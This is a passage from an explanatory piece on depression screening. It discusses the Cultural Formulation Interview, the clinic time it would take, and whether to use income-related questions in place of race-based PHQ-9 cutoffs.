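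The Cultural Formulation Interview, which the American Psychiatric Association added to the DSM in 2013, has 16 open questions. Clinicians ask how patients understand their problem, what they think caused it, how they have coped and what kind of help they want. A patient who describes the problem as exhaustion might mention in answering that they haven't enjoyed anything for months. The interview could reduce missed and mistaken diagnoses, which no cutoff can correct. It doesn't help patients who score below the cutoff, because clinicians don't interview them.

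Studies of the interview have mostly measured whether patients and clinicians find it useful and practical, not whether it makes diagnoses of depression more accurate. If it added 20 minutes to each of the 2,200 interviews in the example, it would take about 730 extra hours, more than lowering the cutoff for everyone would add. Clinics might reasonably save it for difficult cases, such as patients with a high questionnaire score whom the interviewer doesn't consider depressed.

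Social measures could replace race if hardship explains a racial difference in risk. Were and colleagues note that adding such measures to a model can reduce or remove the separate effect of race, but that poor-quality measures add noise. For example, a clinic might interview patients who score 8 or 9 if they also report serious money problems. Section 1557 doesn't list income as a protected characteristic, so this rule would carry less legal risk than a racial cutoff.

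Researchers have not tested whether a PHQ-9 score combined with a question about money predicts an interview diagnosis better than the score combined with race. They could find out fairly cheaply by adding that question to the next study that compares the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews.
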